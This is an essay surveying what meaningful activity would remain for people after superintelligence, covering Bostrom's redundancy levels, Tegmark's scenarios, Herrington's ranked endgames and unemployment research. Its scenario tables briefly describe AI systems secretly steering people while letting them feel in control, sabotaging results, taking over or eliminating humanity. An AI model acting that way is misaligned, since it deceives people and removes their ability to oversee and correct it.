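# Human life after superintelligence: how much meaningful activity would remain

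## What superintelligence would change about human effort

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task, from proving theorems to running a company or writing a eulogy. Most writing about it concerns the danger that it would kill people or take control away from them. A smaller body of work, mostly by philosophers, is about the case where things go well and people then find that almost nothing depends on their efforts. The questions are how much would be left for people to do, and whether it would be worth doing.

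The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was about AI going wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes instead that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and use its powers well. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and human effort is no longer necessary for any practical purpose.

Any discussion of human life after superintelligence has to assume that people survive and that they are materially secure, with food, housing and medicine whether or not they earn anything. Neither assumption is a forecast. When Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, asked Bostrom whether the world was heading for utopia or dystopia, Bostrom replied that it was moving rapidly towards both. The assumptions also leave open who makes the big decisions, whether some people are vastly richer than others, and whether human beings keep the bodies and minds they now have. Much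 of the disagreement about how people would live depends on questions like these.

Hammerton (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, expects many readers to see questions about life after superintelligence as a low priority. In Hammerton's account, Bostrom replies partly that civilization may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and partly that extreme cases help us study values, much as a particle accelerator helps physicists study matter. The second reason is stronger because it does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. A student who realizes that she would keep studying Greek even if no exam, job or friend required it has learned something about why she studies it now.

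No AI system of December 2026 is superintelligent in the sense above, though AI has surpassed the best humans in places. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. Roughly, it says that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications yields the permanent, a number defined from a square table of numbers, although such a sequence does exist for a close relative, the determinant. Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. AI does less well on ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as a ring design or a floor plan, and human judges compare each result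 with a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Hinchcliffe (2026) in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, who takes the figure from Anthropic's published comparisons and warns that it is not a share of the world's jobs. In the same month, the research group Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2 and five other models on work that its own staff do. None of them met the standard for an employee on any task, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* This result slightly understates the models' ability, because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that an earlier model could usually do acceptably in one try, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*. But when Epoch asked that earlier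 model for a graphic in the house style, it crammed in so much that the graphic did not communicate.

### What effort is for

Something has instrumental value when it is worth having because of what it brings about. A bus ticket, for example, has only instrumental value. Something has final value when it is worth having for its own sake. Happiness and friendship are the usual examples, though philosophers disagree about what else has final value. Many things have both kinds. A surgeon may want her patients to live and may also love operating, and she has probably never had to ask how much each matters to her, because operating is how she keeps her patients alive.

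If a machine could operate better than a surgeon who loves operating, her patients would no longer depend on her skill, so it would lose its instrumental value. Choosing her over the machine would even expose a patient to extra risk. Any final value in operating would be untouched in principle, but she could hardly go on cutting people open for the love of it. Automation can therefore end some activities that people love for their own sake, because those activities are only available, or only decent, while somebody needs the result.

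Wealth also cannot make every good plentiful. A positional good is one whose value depends on having more of it than others, such as first place in a race or the largest house in the village. Daniel S. Smith, in a blog post about Bostrom's ideas, mentions Oxford and Harvard, which only a limited number of people can attend. A superintelligence could give everyone a better tutor than Oxford has, but it could not give everyone the distinction of getting in. Some scarcity would therefore remain even in the richest possible world, giving people some reason to compete.

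### Shallow and deep redundancy

"Shallow redundancy" is Bostrom's term for a condition in which society no longer needs paid human work. This requires machines that are cheap and plentiful as well as capable. If the machines were scarce, people might keep their jobs even if machines were better at everything, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary because her own time is worth more when spent on legal work.

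Shallow redundancy leaves people with a fair amount to do. Smith gives the example of Bill Gates, who does not have to work but still has to brush his teeth, and who can hire a trainer but must do the exercise himself if he wants to stay fit. Anyone with a large enough inheritance is already in a similar position. But the comparison makes the future look slightly better than it would be, because rich people today can still help people who are not rich, and there would be less opportunity for that if everyone were secure.

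Under deep redundancy, almost no practical goal requires human effort, not even those that people can now reach only through exercise and study. Hammerton gives two of Bostrom's examples: tiny robots that condition a person's body during sleep, and AI-directed brain editing that adds knowledge and skills without study. Most imagined utopias stop well short of this; they still have problems but handle them better, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observes.

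Superintelligence, by definition, concerns cognitive tasks, so it does not by itself give a person the physical benefits of exercise. Deep redundancy requires the further assumption that superintelligent systems would carry out the research that leads to mature medicine, robotics and neuroscience, and that these fields would then supply results that a person can now get only through her own exertion. Cuthbertson describes this stage as possibly years and possibly millennia away. Claims about deep redundancy are more speculative than claims about shallow redundancy, because someone who doubts that anyone will ever edit a brain precisely enough to produce such results can still accept the shallow kind.

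If it did come, it would extend beyond gyms and classrooms to parenting. Bostrom, whom Cuthbertson quotes, thinks that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute", and that parents who insisted on raising a child themselves might slightly harm the child. The "almost" in the definition allows for a few exceptions, such as a child's drawing of a horse for its parents. A machine could draw a better horse, but the parents do not want the drawing for its quality.

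### Learning German three times

Suppose Ana, a hotel receptionist in Porto, studies German in the evenings because the better-paid shifts go to staff who speak it. She also studies because she has made friends from Hamburg, rather likes the grammar, and enjoys being able to do something her brother can't. But on evenings when she would rather watch television, she studies only because of the pay.

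Now suppose Ana lives under shallow redundancy, where machines run the hotel and her income arrives whether she works or not. She no longer studies German to get better shifts, or because she worries that a colleague who speaks it better will take her place. She still likes the grammar and enjoys being ahead of her brother, but she studies mainly to talk with her friends. An earpiece can interpret for her without a mistake, so she needs German only to talk to them directly. No one can give her the skill, so wanting it is still a good reason to study. But she is no longer under pressure, and can stop on a bad evening without consequences.

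In the last stage, a brain edit would give her fluent German overnight. She would still have all her reasons for wanting to know German, such as talking to her friends, but they would now be reasons to get the edit rather than to study. She would also lose her advantage over her brother, since he could have the same edit a day later. If she had been studying to keep her mind sharp, there would presumably be an edit for that too.

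The reasons that remain are those in which studying is part of what she wants. She may enjoy it. Her friends may be touched that she spent two years on their language, as they might be by a handmade present. Or she may have promised her grandmother, who picked up German on a factory floor in Stuttgart and has since died, that she would learn it the slow way too, and she could not keep that promise by getting the edit.

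Enjoyment is the weakest of these reasons, though people tend to give it first. If Ana wants a pleasant evening, a sufficiently advanced brain implant could give her a more pleasant one without any studying. In Cuthbertson's account, purpose becomes a really hard problem for Bostrom at about this point, when technology can produce pleasure or satisfaction in someone who has not even moved. Ana's enjoyment remains a reason to study only if she wants to enjoy learning German, rather than just have the feeling that learning it gives her. Many people are sure they want the activity and not just the feeling, but few have had to choose between them. Ana's promise is a stronger reason, because she promised to do something herself, and no machine can do that for her.

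### Effort, competition, challenge and purpose

Ana is busy in all three stages, which suggests that asking whether people would have enough to do is too blunt. It helps to distinguish four features of an activity. Effort is the physical or mental exertion it takes. Competition is striving against other people for something that not everyone can have. Challenge is how hard the activity is for the person doing it, with a real chance of failure. Purpose is an end that the person thinks is worth reaching, and it is practical when something outside the activity depends on reaching it.

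Purpose, competition, challenge and effort often occur without one another. Players in a chess tournament have a goal and face fierce competition and a great deal of challenge, but the game has no practical purpose. A father who sits up with a sick child has a strong purpose and no rival, and often little challenge, since he only has to fetch water, change a cloth and stay awake. Shelling peas for three hours takes effort but is not difficult. People in a lottery compete for a prize with almost no effort.

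More purpose is not always better. A father caring for a sick child has a real purpose, but nobody would make a child ill to give him one, and a world with a cure is better even though it takes that purpose away. Many of the purposes that superintelligence would remove also consist in dealing with somebody's misfortune, which is a reason to regret their loss less. Chess doesn't depend on misfortune, so people can hold a tournament in a world where everybody is well. They may find it harder to explain why it matters who wins there, although chess players have never seemed to need much of an explanation.

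The two kinds of redundancy also affect the four measures unevenly. Shallow redundancy removes the effort and purpose of earning a living, and the competition for jobs, but German remains as difficult to learn as before. Deep redundancy removes most practical purposes, but people can still compete for first place, so they could in theory lead strenuous, competitive lives in which the outcome of a contest affected nothing outside it. They could also lead very easy lives that still had some purpose. Ana, for example, might take the edit after all and still visit her grandmother's grave every November because she said she would.

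## How the proposed futures have been classified

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom sorts futures by what people no longer need, using a scale that includes shallow and deep redundancy. Other writers sort them by who holds power, how happy people would be, or whether anyone has settled on a final goal. What people would do all day comes up mostly in passing, so two futures can be classified close together and still give people very different lives.

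### What people no longer need

Bostrom distinguishes five kinds of utopia, which Smith describes in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. The most modest is a governance and culture utopia, which has excellent laws and customs, whether feminist, Marxist or of some other kind. People there still face illness and shortages but, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, they get good free health care and a fair share of resources. In a post-scarcity utopia, resources are abundant, though people have to work to put them to use. In a post-work utopia, nobody has to sell their labour, a condition called shallow redundancy. A post-instrumental utopia brings deep redundancy, in which people don't even need to brush their own teeth to keep them clean. In a plastic utopia, people can also reshape their bodies, minds and feelings at will.

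Post-scarcity and post-work are separate levels because wealth alone does not stop people from working. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes expected people to be four to eight times richer within a century and to hardly need to work. Bostrom guesses that people now work perhaps a quarter less than in Keynes's time. They have taken most of the gain as consumption, much of it spent on positional goods, such as a yacht longer than another billionaire's. Under full automation, people might want more money just as much, but nobody would pay them for work that a machine does better and more cheaply.

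Bostrom's term "solved world" means a world that has dealt with its practical problems through mature technology and good government, though people in it may not get everything they want.

The earlier steps remove people's needs, but the step to a plastic utopia gives them new power, including power over their own wants. Someone who is bored in a post-instrumental utopia has to find something to do, whereas in a plastic utopia she could have the boredom removed.

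The levels also indicate little about whether life is good, since a society could reach the post-work level and still treat its people terribly. Bostrom matches each kind of utopia with a kind of dystopia, and puts *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Brave New World* at the level of governance and culture.

### Who is in control

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) starts by asking readers seven questions about what they want, including whether they want superintelligence at all, whether humans or machines should be in control, and whether life should spread into space. He then describes twelve scenarios, which Conn (2017) summarizes in about a sentence each in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Some involve cyborgs (humans with machine parts) or uploads (human minds running as software).

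| Scenario | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace under property rights | Owners, the richest of them AIs |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | The AI |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace with a guaranteed income and no private property | Humans |
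| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only to stop anyone building another | Humans, on everything else |
| Protector god | A hidden AI nudges events to make people happy and lets them feel in control | The AI has the last word |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill | The humans who hold it |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | The AI |
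| Descendants | AIs replace humanity, and people come to see them as worthy children | The AIs |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and hate it | The AI |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research that leads to superintelligence | A human government |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish | Humans |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means before it builds a superintelligence | Nobody |

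Tegmark's twelve scenarios differ mainly in who is in control. Tegmark notes that the libertarian utopia and the benevolent dictatorship both have extreme wealth and technology, but differ in who is in charge and what those in charge are trying to achieve. Only six of the twelve scenarios contain both a superintelligence and a surviving human population. The egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence, but it is still a useful comparison because machines do nearly all the work there.

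Tegmark discusses what people would do, usually when he lists a scenario's downsides. His benevolent dictator, an AI, divides the Earth into sectors for activities such as learning, art, parties and religion. In the knowledge sector, people can ask the AI to lead them close to an insight and then let them discover it for themselves. Tegmark objects that everyone knows the AI got there first, so nobody faces a true challenge. The one-line summary of the scenario includes the AI's strict rules but none of this.

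The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark helped to found, surveyed the public when the book came out. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the first 14,866 people's answers about whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Anyone could take it, and people who buy a book about AI or visit the website of an institute that worries about AI are not representative of humanity, even in a sample this large. They also answered in 2017, when few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

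### How well things turn out

Sean Herrington used to think that people would either align AI (get it to pursue what they intend) and live happily ever after, or fail and all die. His *Ranking the endgames of AI development* (2025) replaces those two outcomes with a tree of eleven yes-or-no questions.

Two of the questions concern whether superintelligence becomes an issue at all. The first is whether a catastrophe sets technology back so far that it has not recovered a century from now. The second is whether anyone builds a system that the best human cannot beat more than half the time at any useful task done on a computer.

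Several other questions are about control. Can people give an AI an abstract preference and be more than 90% sure that the AI will follow it in unfamiliar situations? Does AI take over the planet's resources in a way that humans cannot reverse? Does it serve only the people who made it? Do ten or fewer companies control it?

Herrington also asks whether the population falls by more than 99.9% in the century after a takeover, whether more than half of people would rather be alive than dead, and whether people are better off on average than in 2025. He also asks whether society values the welfare of animals and of AIs that may be sentient. The eleventh question covers a freak accident in which developers know how to align a superintelligence but get a plus or minus sign wrong in its training, so it pursues the opposite of what they want.

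The tree has twelve outcomes, which Herrington ranks from best to worst. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

1. ASI eutopia: a few firms run aligned AI, society chooses its values, and animals and perhaps AIs count too.
2. Decentralised ASI: many people or groups control superintelligences.
3. No ASI: humanity decides not to build it, or cannot.
4. Semi-aligned ASI: society chooses the AI's values, but only humans benefit.
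5. ASI aligned to creators: a company or government has almost sole control.
6. Misaligned AI without takeover: the AI sometimes sabotages results, but science advances.
7. AI takeover with positive externalities: AI rules, and people do well out of it.
8. AI tyranny: AI rules, and people are worse off than today.
9. Major catastrophe: a nuclear war, an engineered disease or something similar.
10. Everyone dies.
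11. S-risk, short for suffering risk: people survive but would prefer to be dead.
12. Hyper risk: the AI sets out to make people suffer.

The ranking is Herrington's own. He describes himself as largely utilitarian and is willing to use a rough estimate of how happy the average person would be. Activity therefore counts only so far as it affects happiness, and a world of contented idlers could rank as high as a world of contented explorers. The first and fourth outcomes differ in how animals and AIs are treated, with factory farms possibly still running in the fourth, but people could spend their days in exactly the same way in both.

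The categories are also very broad. One reader, AnthonyC, tried to place *Friendship Is Optimal*, a story in which an AI persuades people to move into a virtual world of cartoon ponies. He put it seventh but thought it could also go eighth, tenth or eleventh, a range that runs from people doing well to everyone being dead. His uncertainty was about how to judge life in that world rather than about what happens there. Longer lists don't help much. *60+ Possible Futures*, which borrows from Tegmark's scenarios, sorts futures by whether anyone builds human-level AI, whether people survive and how much they change. Its "Human retirement" entry gives people a life of leisure and recreation but doesn't describe what they do with it.

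### A destination or a process

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a more recent survey, was published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. "Post-AGI" here describes a world already transformed by advanced AI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The survey excludes catastrophes and groups the hopeful proposals into five clusters, each of which depends on assumptions that could fail.

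In the abundance cluster, AI makes everyone so much richer that fighting over shares isn't worth it, and AI agents make deals easy to negotiate. This works only if power stays spread out, defending is easier than attacking, and people care more about how much they have than about having more than others. The last assumption looks weak, since billionaires still compete to own the biggest yachts.

Liberal pluralists want different groups to pursue their own ideas of a good life, with nobody able to impose theirs and everyone free to leave. People who leave must have somewhere to go, and something must protect their right to leave, even from a superintelligence. The groups must also agree on ground rules despite disagreeing about almost everything else.

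People who favour waypoint futures believe humanity does not yet know enough to make permanent choices, so it should keep its options open while it thinks. They assume that more thought would make progress and be worth the delay. Their approach also requires institutions that can keep those options open without becoming permanent themselves.

In a less cheerful future, the cosmic bargain, humanity accepts a limited part of the universe and leaves the rest to AI successors, on condition that they let people flourish in the human part. The successors could take everything, so they would need a reason to offer the deal and keep honouring it. The human share would also have to be big enough for a good life.

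The last cluster relies on AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI looks for wishes that humanity would share on reflection. The approach assumes that an AI can work out those wishes without distorting them. It also assumes that people's considered wishes partly agree or, in versions that give each person a separate AI representative, that the representatives can reach a compromise.

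A single future could draw on several of these clusters. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* also makes a more useful distinction, between visions that fix a destination and visions that fix a process. A cosmic bargain is a destination because it sets out how the universe is to be divided. Liberal pluralism is a process because it protects the right to leave and accepts whatever communities people then form. People who choose a destination have to be right about what is good before they reach it. Choosing a process gives them longer to correct mistakes, but they still have to get some rules right at the start, because even a rule against permanent rules must be hard to change if it is to protect anyone.

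The philosopher William MacAskill's idea of viatopia is a clear example of a process. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes it as a stopping place on the way to a nearly ideal future, which people can reach before they know what that future would contain. A teenager unsure what to do in life can still see the point of a good education. Similarly, a society could pursue wealth, knowledge, safety from catastrophe and open debate before knowing what they were for. MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal end state and has a poor record, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

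More precisely, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a guarantee of the best feasible outcome. Expected value here is the average over the society's possible futures, weighted by their probability, and the best feasible outcome is defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If the guarantee is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching that outcome and a 40% chance of an outcome worth nothing has an expected value of 60 and qualifies, while a comfortable society that is certain to stay at 30 does not.

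### What each future leaves people to do

Almost all these hopeful visions assume cured diseases, clean energy and general prosperity, but they are much vaguer about people. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, most leave it unclear whether humans keep making the decisions that matter, become protected beneficiaries of smarter systems, or disappear. One proposal outside the five clusters is more specific about the human role. It would have people do the understanding and deciding themselves, with AI as a tool. But it only addresses who decides, and people who vote on major questions twice a year would still need something to do the rest of the time.

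The classifications can differ widely in how they treat the same two futures, as Tegmark's egalitarian utopia and protector god show. The egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003). Robots build whatever anyone asks for from free designs, everyone has an income, and people still invent things out of curiosity or for the respect of their peers. The protector god hides, so it can give people only as much technology as they can understand and reinvent themselves with a few hints. Tegmark does not compare the two populations' wealth, but if the hidden AI had nudged its people towards the same robots and incomes, both worlds would be at Bostrom's post-work level. Tegmark separates them because humans govern one and an AI has final authority in the other. In Herrington's ranking, the egalitarian utopia would presumably come third, as a world without superintelligence, and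 the protector god's world seventh, as a benign takeover.

A chemist in the egalitarian utopia and another in the protector god's world could each find a cure for the same disease after ten years of equal effort, and be equally proud. Without the first chemist, patients would have waited longer for the cure. The second got the idea from a dream that the AI gave her and could have given to somebody else. Her counterfactual difference, meaning how much better things went because she acted, may therefore be close to zero, though she would never find out. Whether that takes anything away from her ten years of work is a question about value, which more detail about the technology can't answer.

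Futures can be sorted by activity, that is, by how much effort, competition, challenge and purpose each would leave an ordinary adult. "High" means roughly as much as a working life has today. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on a disputed value judgement.

| Future | Effort | Competition | Challenge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-work utopia | Medium: jobs go, but fitness and skill still take practice | Medium: nobody competes for jobs, but status stays scarce | Medium: hard things stay hard, but people can avoid them | Medium: people still look after their health, learning and families |
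| Post-instrumental utopia | Low: almost no practical result requires it | Medium: only one person can come first | Medium*: people can take on hard tasks, if difficulty they choose counts | Low*: promises and traditions remain, and people disagree about their weight |
| Plastic utopia | Low: people can even remove the wish to exert themselves | Low to medium: contests survive among those who keep the wish to win | Low*: anyone can alter themselves until a task is easy, though a difficulty they keep may count | Low*: anyone can have the feeling of purpose, which may or may not be enough |
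| Libertarian utopia, human-only zones | High: life is much as it is today, with more money | High: people still do business and try to outdo each other | High: the zones ban machines as intelligent as people | High*: people meet real needs, but only because they keep the machines out |
| Libertarian utopia, mixed zones | Low: people who sold land to AIs live on the income | Medium: people can compete with each other but not with the AIs | Medium*: upgraded minds can try harder problems, if the upgraded person is still the same person | Low: machines supply nearly everything |
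| Benevolent dictator | Low: machines meet every need | Medium: people can compete at games but not for power | Low*: Tegmark calls rock climbing there mere entertainment, and climbers may disagree | Low*: the AI has already made the discoveries, though religious people may still have ends of their own |
| Egalitarian utopia | Medium: robots make the goods, and people invent because they want to | Low: extra money is of little use, though people still want respect | High: inventors work on problems that nobody has solved | High: new technology comes only from people |
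| Protector god | High: nobody openly does people's work for them | High: people run their own affairs, including their rivalries | High: people can still fail, though the AI prevents the worst | High*: people solve real problems, sometimes with ideas the AI planted |
| Enslaved god | Medium: cautious controllers use only inventions that people can build | High: control of the AI is worth almost any fight | High for the controllers, who must keep the AI confined and govern well | High for the controllers; others have what the controllers allow them |
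| Viatopia | Medium: plenty reduces toil, but deliberation takes work | Medium: people compete to persuade each other and avoid war | High: few questions are harder than what to aim for | High*: the whole future depends on the answer, but an AI might find it sooner |

Gatekeeper has no row because it would leave people roughly where the egalitarian utopia does, with a guard against anyone building a superintelligence.

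How much meaningful activity remains in a proposed future depends less on wealth or on who is in control than on whether people can get results without doing the work. The egalitarian utopia and the benevolent dictatorship both abolish want, but inventors in the utopia still have real problems to solve, while under the dictatorship the answers already exist. The benevolent dictator and the protector god are both AIs with overwhelming power, yet they leave people very different amounts to do. People still have to do the work in the egalitarian utopia because the machines don't know the answers, and under the protector god because it withholds most of its answers.

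Disputes about value affect only challenge and purpose. How much effort a future demands and how many rivals a person has depend on its machines and institutions, so people with quite different values could agree about both. They could also agree on every fact about viatopia and still differ about its purpose. If it matters that people work out the right answer themselves, they have a great deal to do, but if it only matters that humanity reaches it, they should hand the question to whatever can answer it best. Forethought concedes that the period of reflection could be short with superintelligent help, so even the work of finding the answer might not last.

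The human-only zones score highest on every measure. People in them farm, trade and teach because they need to, but the need exists only because they have banned the machines next door, which could do all of this work. That makes their purposes look partly artificial, like the rule against picking up the ball in golf, although a farmer who grows her family's food is hardly playing a game. The arrangement may also be fragile. Tegmark points out that even a committed opponent of the machines might sell them some land to save a sick child, as most parents would.

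## Leisure and community after paid work ends

A post-work utopia could keep people busy without banning machines. Under shallow redundancy, where paid work is no longer needed, people still have to exercise, study and practise for themselves. They also bring up their children, visit their parents, and argue with their neighbours about where the bus stop should go. Hammerton reports that Bostrom thinks the problem of purpose in such a world is "relatively superficial". It may feel more serious to someone who has spent thirty years in one trade. Most of *Deep Utopia* is about deep redundancy, where even these unpaid efforts are no longer needed.

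Bostrom expects nearly full unemployment. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), he names priests, prostitutes and politicians as exceptions, because their customers or voters may insist on a human even when a machine has the same abilities. The economist Alex Imas expects a "relational sector" of such jobs. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, points out that people would get these jobs through their connections, because knowledge would no longer set applicants apart. There might not be many such jobs, since a parish, for example, needs only one priest. Most adults would live on something other than wages, such as a public payment or a share of the income machines generate.

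### The case for leisure

Bostrom proposes a leisure culture that would teach people to live well without a job, much as schools now prepare them to hold one. In the passage Hammerton quotes, this culture would "encourage rewarding interests and hobbies" and promote spirituality, conversation, and the appreciation of art, sport, nature and food. The idea is that leisure takes skill and that most people have had little practice. Keynes had the same worry almost a century ago, writing that "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy," a line quoted in The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*.

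The Economist mentions several precedents for life after paid work: aristocrats and bohemians, who enjoy the arts, monastics, athletes and the retired. Plato thought people should spend their leisure on worship, singing and dancing, and Aristotle held that happiness belongs to people with leisure, not the busy. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *A leisurely guide to a spiritual life*, medieval religious orders shared this view. Augustine thought that a person should take on business when charity requires it and otherwise contemplate the truth. The Hedgehog Review (2023) calls this outlook a leisure ethic, meaning a preference for free time and an understanding of how best to spend it.

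Most historical groups that lived without paid work relied on other people's labour. Athenian citizens had slaves, and aristocrats had tenants and servants. Machines could take over that role, so this reliance weakens the precedents less than it seems to. A bigger problem is that a whole population could not easily have what these groups had. Aristocrats had power and rank over everybody else. Monks chose their life, completed a period of probation, and followed a strict timetable that included manual labour. Their example suggests that people can live well without wages if an institution structures their days, which is rather different from having all day free.

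Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, doubts that most people would lose much if work ended. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster.) He thinks work is meaningful only for a minority. Many others like the company but find the work itself tedious, so a world without jobs could offer the company without the tedium. Chapman imagines a greatly improved version of village life, which he considers a natural way for people to live. He also thinks that new meanings always replace the ones that fade.

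The philosopher John Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that work is bad for most people most of the time, including many who enjoy it, and that society should hurry to make human workers obsolete. He objects partly because jobs come with bosses and leave people little say over their own time. People can find excellence, community, status and a chance to contribute in hobbies and voluntary work, but he thinks their jobs usually leave them too little time to do so. He worries much more about automation outside work, which he thinks could block achievement and make people passive. He would rather people responded by moving into virtual worlds than by merging with machines.

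Danaher's claim that people misjudge their own jobs is hard to test, because if a bus driver says she likes driving a bus, he can reply that she has not noticed what it does to her. Chapman's claim is easier to check, and may be too optimistic about which jobs will be automated first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares how satisfying and meaningful people find 417 occupations with how exposed each one is to automation. Dull jobs were the most exposed in estimates from 2013, but that pattern weakened or even reversed in estimates from 2023, because language models can do much of what teachers, therapists and senior executives do. Exposure is only an estimate of which tasks could be automated, not a count of lost jobs, but the minority with meaningful work may have to give it up while other people are still doing tedious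 work.

Village life also has drawbacks. Chapman expects readers to object that it is constricted and repetitive. Collier thinks relationships will probably replace jobs as the source of structure and identity, and fears that world. When Clearer Thinking's host asked Bostrom for a good version of a society in which everyone is watched, he suggested a village or a kibbutz, where people know what everyone is like and a cheat can't just move on to the next victim. But he said his gut sympathies were with the punks. A job gives many people a way out of such places, with colleagues who didn't know them at school and money their families don't control. A universal income would replace the money. An improved village would also need the right to leave, which liberal pluralists insist on.

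### Why other sources of meaning may be out of reach

Optimists argue that work is one of many sources of meaning. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, agrees and accepts that some of the others may be better, but objects that they may be of no use to a particular person whose life has centered on something else.

Scripter argues that in a country where most adults have jobs, having one is also proof of being a respectable member of society. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, whom Scripter quotes, thinks that people who lose their jobs are pushed to see themselves as freeloaders. Scripter also argues that commitments build up over years and become part of who somebody is, and that people can't transfer them to something else just by deciding to. Scripter's example is long-haul truckers who lose their jobs to self-driving trucks. A man who has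 thought of himself as a trucker for twenty-five years might be free to take up music, but he has no training in it and perhaps no interest. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem.

Losing work is worse when it happens suddenly and to many people at once. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life a "meaning whack", and the disappearance of a whole kind of source a "meaning wipe". A trucker whose firm goes bankrupt has suffered a whack, but he is still a trucker and can apply to another firm. If trucking itself disappears, he has nowhere to apply. A basic income, which Scripter suspects may be necessary, would pay his rent in either case but would not give him back an occupation.

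Scripter limits the argument to a transitional period in which many people still have jobs. He grants that it may not apply once nobody has worked for a long time, so he and Chapman may disagree less about what life would be like then than about how easily adults can adjust to it. The transition could also outlast the change in technology. Machines might take over every job in ten years, but a trucker who was forty at the time could live for another fifty and still remember his work.

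Agatonović (2025), in the journal *Humanology*, makes a stronger objection, which time would not remove. He argues that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic tie between work and the meaning and values of human life, since work has traditionally been a means of self-realization. The plausibility of this claim depends largely on what counts as work. If work means paid employment, the claim is hard to believe, because it implies that a woman who raised five children and never earned a wage was cut off from this source of meaning. The claim is much more plausible if work means any serious effort to make or change something. But shallow redundancy, which eliminates only jobs, would still leave people with a great deal of such work, all of it unpaid, so on this reading the objection applies to deep redundancy and hardly at all to shallow redundancy.

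### What happens to people without jobs

Nobody has observed a rich society in which no one works, but researchers have studied many people without jobs. Gabriel (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, reviews evidence on the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses in several parts of the world. The factors that stand out are whether people chose to stop working, whether they can get work's less obvious benefits elsewhere, such as from volunteering or hobbies, and the norms and safety nets around them.

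The classic study is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal was an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, leaving about three-quarters of its 478 families dependent on unemployment payments. The researchers moved in during the winter of 1931–32, collected diaries of people's days, and timed how fast they walked. The villagers had more free time than before but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. About two-thirds of the men the researchers watched walking along the main street stopped at least twice. Far fewer women did, because they still had households to run.

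Marienthal resembles a post-work world in that most of the neighbours were out of work too. That was not enough to produce a leisure culture, but the villagers also lived under conditions that a post-work society could mostly avoid. They were desperately poor, and the families who coped best had the most money, about 34 schillings a month for each adult, compared with 19 in the most apathetic families. The villagers had grown up expecting to work and hoped to do so again. Officials could stop a person's payments for doing odd jobs, and one man lost his after helping to fell trees in return for firewood.

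Later research confirms that unemployment is bad for people and helps to explain why. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser's *Unemployment impairs mental health* (2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, against 16% of people with jobs. The gap was wider in countries with weak unemployment protection, so income matters, as it did in Marienthal. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) used British survey data and found that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were also unemployed, and that this effect was stronger for men.

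*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014), a German study, comes close to isolating the stigma of unemployment. It followed unemployed people into retirement and found that their life satisfaction rose substantially when they became pensioners, even though they still had no job. The best explanation is that pensioners, unlike unemployed people, aren't expected to work. Bostrom similarly notes that nobody pities children for being out of work. If nobody had a job, this part of the harm of unemployment ought to disappear, at least for people too young to remember the stigma.

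An experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh is less encouraging. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 people in the camps to receive weekly cash, a job that paid the same amount, or neither. The job improved people's well-being substantially more than the cash alone, and 66% of those who had it were willing to continue for a while without pay. Income can't easily explain the difference, since the pay was equal, and neither can envy of employed neighbours, since hardly anyone in the camps had regular work. However, the refugees had very little else to do, while people in a rich society would have choirs, allotments and football clubs. The refugees' willingness to work unpaid also suggests that they wanted a useful task more than to be employees.

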